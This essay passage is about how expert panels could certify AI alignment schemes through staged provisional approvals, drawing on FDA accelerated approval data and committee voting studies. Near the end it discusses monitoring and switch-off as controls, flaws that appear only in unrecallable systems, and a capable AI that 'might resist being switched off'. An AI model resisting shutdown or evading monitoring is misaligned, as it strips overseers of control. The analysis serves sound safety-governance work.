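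Herding could therefore produce most of the observed gap without any change in the discussions. But the model assumes that members were equally well informed before and after 2007, so it would attribute the effects of better discussion to an end to herding. The other study measured the discussions directly, but any other change around 2007 could also have affected them. Both explanations are probably partly right, and they lead to the same advice about how to vote.

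Members voting in turn said yes slightly more often, 66% of the time compared with 61%. Newham and Midjord find that herds form in both directions, and that the rare herds towards a wrong answer make voting in turn worse. Neither finding supports the idea that the first no simply frightens everyone else into rejecting.

Some evidence goes against herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines an FDA panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and finds that members who spoke or voted later were more likely to be in the minority. This would be expected if late voters used their colleagues' support for a device as cover for voting no. But the speaking-order effect also appeared in meetings where everyone voted at once, so seeing earlier votes can't be the whole cause. The sample also left out unanimous votes, where herding should be most common.

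Voting simultaneously takes alignment judges almost no extra effort, and it matters most where the evidence is weak. In Newham and Midjord's model, committees that vote in turn do particularly badly when each member's information is imprecise. A simultaneous vote would be harder to arrange for the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence asks for. Researchers announce their opinions publicly over months, and most will have read what the famous ones think before forming a view. Counting those announcements would amount to a long sequential vote, so an organiser would do better to collect sealed answers on a single day.

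### A certificate in four steps

A panel could also divide the certificate itself. The ladder below is one way to do it.

| Step | What the judges endorse | What it permits | What would revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skilled critics attacked the scheme for six months and found no fatal flaw | Money for experiments | A convincing counterexample |
| 2 | The scheme worked on weaker, contained systems | Tests on stronger systems | A failure that others can reproduce |
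| 3 | The scheme is safe enough for limited use under monitoring | A small deployment that people can switch off | A serious incident, or monitoring that stops working |
| 4 | The scheme works | The full prize, deployment or change in the law | Any of the above |

The lower steps are easier to endorse because they claim less. If a scheme passes step 1 and fails two years later, the judges' statement about the six months is still true. Critics can blame them only for choosing weak attackers or overlooking a flaw. Suppose a judge would lose 99 units if a full certificate failed but only 4 from an embarrassment at step 1, and would gain 1 from a success at either. To endorse the full claim, the judge then has to be at least 99% sure of it, compared with 80% for the narrow one. The social threshold is also low at this step, since a mistake wastes only money and researchers' time.

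Each approval also leads to a test of the scheme. Suppose a scheme starts with an even chance of working, and 90% of good schemes and 30% of bad ones pass each of the first three steps. Passing one step then triples the odds that the scheme works.

| Steps passed | Odds that it works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| One | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Two | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Three | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |

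A panel that had to give one verdict at the start, with a threshold of 0.9, would have rejected this scheme and learned nothing more about it. But when verdicts are given in stages, wrong rejections add up. Only 73% of good schemes would pass all three steps at the first attempt, so a panel should let proposers repair a scheme and try again. It should also test the repaired version, which Apollo Research never got to do with Claude Opus 4.

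Alignment researchers discussed a similar idea when talking about paying a thousand researchers to work on alignment for three months. One participant described bronze, silver and gold challenges for *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Researchers should be able to meet the bronze challenge within a couple of years. The gold challenge would require them to reliably detect deceptive systems and the other properties that a competent civilisation would want to check for before running dangerously powerful AI. The participant thought these challenges might be easier to specify than a prize for solving alignment.

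Unlike with the ladder, different methods can win at different tiers, so a bronze medal wouldn't mean that the winning method was on its way to gold. A funder might pay for years of bronze-level work that never leads to a higher tier. But nobody could reasonably accuse a judge who awarded a bronze of having certified a superintelligence.

Another participant in the same conversation would have kept the task open-ended and let a majority of judges decide what counted as progress. To make this fair, the judges would tell researchers before and during the three months what they would accept. Such guidance would also suit a ladder, because proposers could learn what the next step required before spending a year on it. But a judge may find it harder to reject a scheme after advising on it.

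### What happened to provisional drug approvals

The FDA has granted provisional approvals since 1992, when it created *accelerated approval* in response to the AIDS epidemic. It can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but the company must then run trials to confirm that patients benefit. If the trials don't confirm a benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Each approval covers a particular use, so a drug may lose approval for one use and keep it for others.

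Two teams have counted the results of accelerated approval. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, covered every disease. They worked for the drug company Amgen and defended the programme. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, looked only at cancer, which accounts for most of the recent accelerated approvals.

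| | All diseases, at the end of 2021 (Beakes-Read and colleagues) | Cancer, in August 2024 (Tibau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional approvals | 278 | 167 |
| Confirmed | 50% | 61% |
| Withdrawn | 12% | 19% |
| Unresolved | 38% | 20% |

Of the 107 unresolved approvals in the wider count, 77 had been on the market for less than 3.2 years, the median time to confirmation for those that were confirmed.

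FDA officials approved many drugs on weak evidence and later changed their minds about many of them. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that experts will never do either. Nearly a quarter of the cancer approvals that reached an outcome ended in withdrawal, so the officials were taking real risks.

Withdrawal has often been slow. The median time to withdrawal for the cancer drugs was 3.8 years, both overall and when a confirmatory trial had already begun at the time of approval, but 7.3 years when one hadn't. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* gives more recent figures for drugs that the FDA approved on trials with no comparison group. By August 2025, companies had lost or given up 23 of these approvals, after an average of 5.0 years and in one case 10.1. Of the 67 still awaiting confirmation, 18 were past the deadline for their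 trials. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* reports one withdrawal for lack of evidence among 57 approvals, and it took more than eleven years.

Beakes-Read and colleagues argue that the FDA has become much faster at withdrawing approvals. The median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for approvals granted in 1992–2001, 9.7 years for 2002–2011 and 3.5 years for 2012–2021. But they counted withdrawals only up to the end of 2021, so the last figure leaves out any that came later. Approvals from that period had been followed for at most ten years, and most for far less. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the FDA had started to hold public meetings about doubtful approvals, but the comparison exaggerates it.

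Early approval also helped patients. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects on 178,708 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, who got cancer drugs early through this route. About 17% took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and about 45% took one that lengthened patients' lives in trials. Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained.

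Just three approvals produced 68% of those extra years. Alignment schemes could easily follow the same pattern, with most provisional certificates achieving little and one or two achieving a great deal. A panel that looked only at its failure rate would then underrate the programme.

The same study also shows how a later step can weaken. About 80% of the patients took drugs that the FDA later confirmed, while 45% took drugs that had extended life in trials, partly because companies can often use another surrogate measure in the confirmatory trial. For an alignment ladder, the equivalent would be confirming a scheme at step 4 with a slightly bigger version of the test from step 2.

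### Deadlines

A judge who fears blame can also put off the verdict, and a ladder of staged verdicts provides several chances to do so. Deadlines penalize delay, which has the same effect as rewarding endorsement. If a judge loses 99 from a failed endorsement and gains 1 from a successful one, the judge will endorse only when the probability of success is at least 0.99. If missing a deadline also brings complaints and pressure equal to a loss of 9, that threshold falls to 0.90.

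The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies for reviews in return for faster decisions. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. According to CTV News, the drugs approved just before a deadline included Rezulin, a diabetes drug, and Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

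The FDA disputed the statistics. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready and could always refuse one. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. Borderline drugs are also more likely to still be under review as a deadline approaches, so some of the extra problems may have come from the drugs themselves and not from haste. The result still fits the fee calculation, because a deadline should mainly affect cases a judge would otherwise have held back.

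To stop a panel from stalling, organisers could set a deadline for steps 1 and 2, where a hasty yes does little harm, and none for steps 3 and 4. They could also put pressure on the proposer by having a provisional certificate lapse on a fixed date unless the proposer has produced the promised evidence and the judges have voted to renew it.

### When a certificate is hard to take back

People may treat a provisional certificate as final. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* followed treatment for five cancers in which a drug had won accelerated approval and later lost it. Between approval and withdrawal, 26% of new treatments used one of these drugs. The share was 35.5% before researchers published the trial that failed to confirm a benefit, and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. Doctors evidently responded to the failed trial, but many kept prescribing the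 drug while its approval stood. Provisional approvals also spread abroad, because many countries refer to FDA decisions when they make their own, as *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals* points out.

An AI company with a step 1 certificate would have a strong incentive to tell customers, truthfully, that independent experts had examined its method and found no fatal flaw. Many people would take that to mean "safe". The panel can print the certificate's limits on it, but people may not read them.

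Revoking a certificate also brings its own blame, since the judges have to admit in public that something they endorsed wasn't good enough. Let k be what this costs a judge. Keeping the certificate is worth p × s − (1 − p) × f to the judge, and revoking it is worth −k, so the judge prefers to revoke only when

p < (f − k) / (s + f).

With f = 99, s = 1 and k = 20, this is 0.79. Fear of blame keeps the judge from endorsing the scheme until they are 99% sure, and then from revoking the endorsement until their confidence falls below 79%. If the social threshold is 0.9, people should stop using the scheme once the judge's confidence falls below 90%, but they will go on using it until that confidence falls below 79%.

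FDA staff call an approval "dangling" if the confirmatory trial has failed to show a benefit but the drug is still on sale for that use. In 2021 the agency put six dangling approvals before its cancer committee at a public meeting, and the companies then gave up four. A panel could likewise ask new judges to decide whether to revoke a certificate, since they wouldn't have to admit a mistake of their own. Automatic expiry should help too. If judges lose nothing by letting a certificate lapse, they will renew it only if they would have been willing to grant it in the first place. But by then thousands of businesses may depend on the system, and the pressure to renew could be enormous.

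The benefit of limited use depends on how reliably people can end it. Suppose a failed scheme would do 999 times as much harm as a wrong rejection if nobody stopped it. If monitoring lets people stop 99 failures out of 100 before they do harm, the expected harm of a false endorsement falls to about 10 times that of a wrong rejection, and the social threshold for limited use drops from 0.999 to about 0.91. If monitoring lets them stop only half, the threshold is still 0.998, so limited use is hardly safer than full use. A company can stop selling a drug, but nobody can retrieve the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. A sufficiently capable system might also resist being switched off.

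The ladder's most serious problem is between steps 3 and 4. The lower steps would use only systems that people can still control. Suppose a scheme starts with an even chance of working, and one bad scheme in ten has a flaw that appears only in a system too powerful to recall. Even if the lower steps caught every other bad scheme and passed every good one, the odds that a scheme works after passing all three would be only 10 to 1, or a probability of about 0.91. More tests of the same kind wouldn't raise that probability.

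That would be enough for a prize with a social threshold of 0.9. A ban with a threshold of 0.999 would require that no more than about one bad scheme in a thousand have such a flaw, and nobody has a record of past cases to estimate the share from. A panel could still use the lower steps to eliminate schemes that fail early. But it would have to decide from argument alone whether success on systems that people can switch off is evidence of success on one that they can't.
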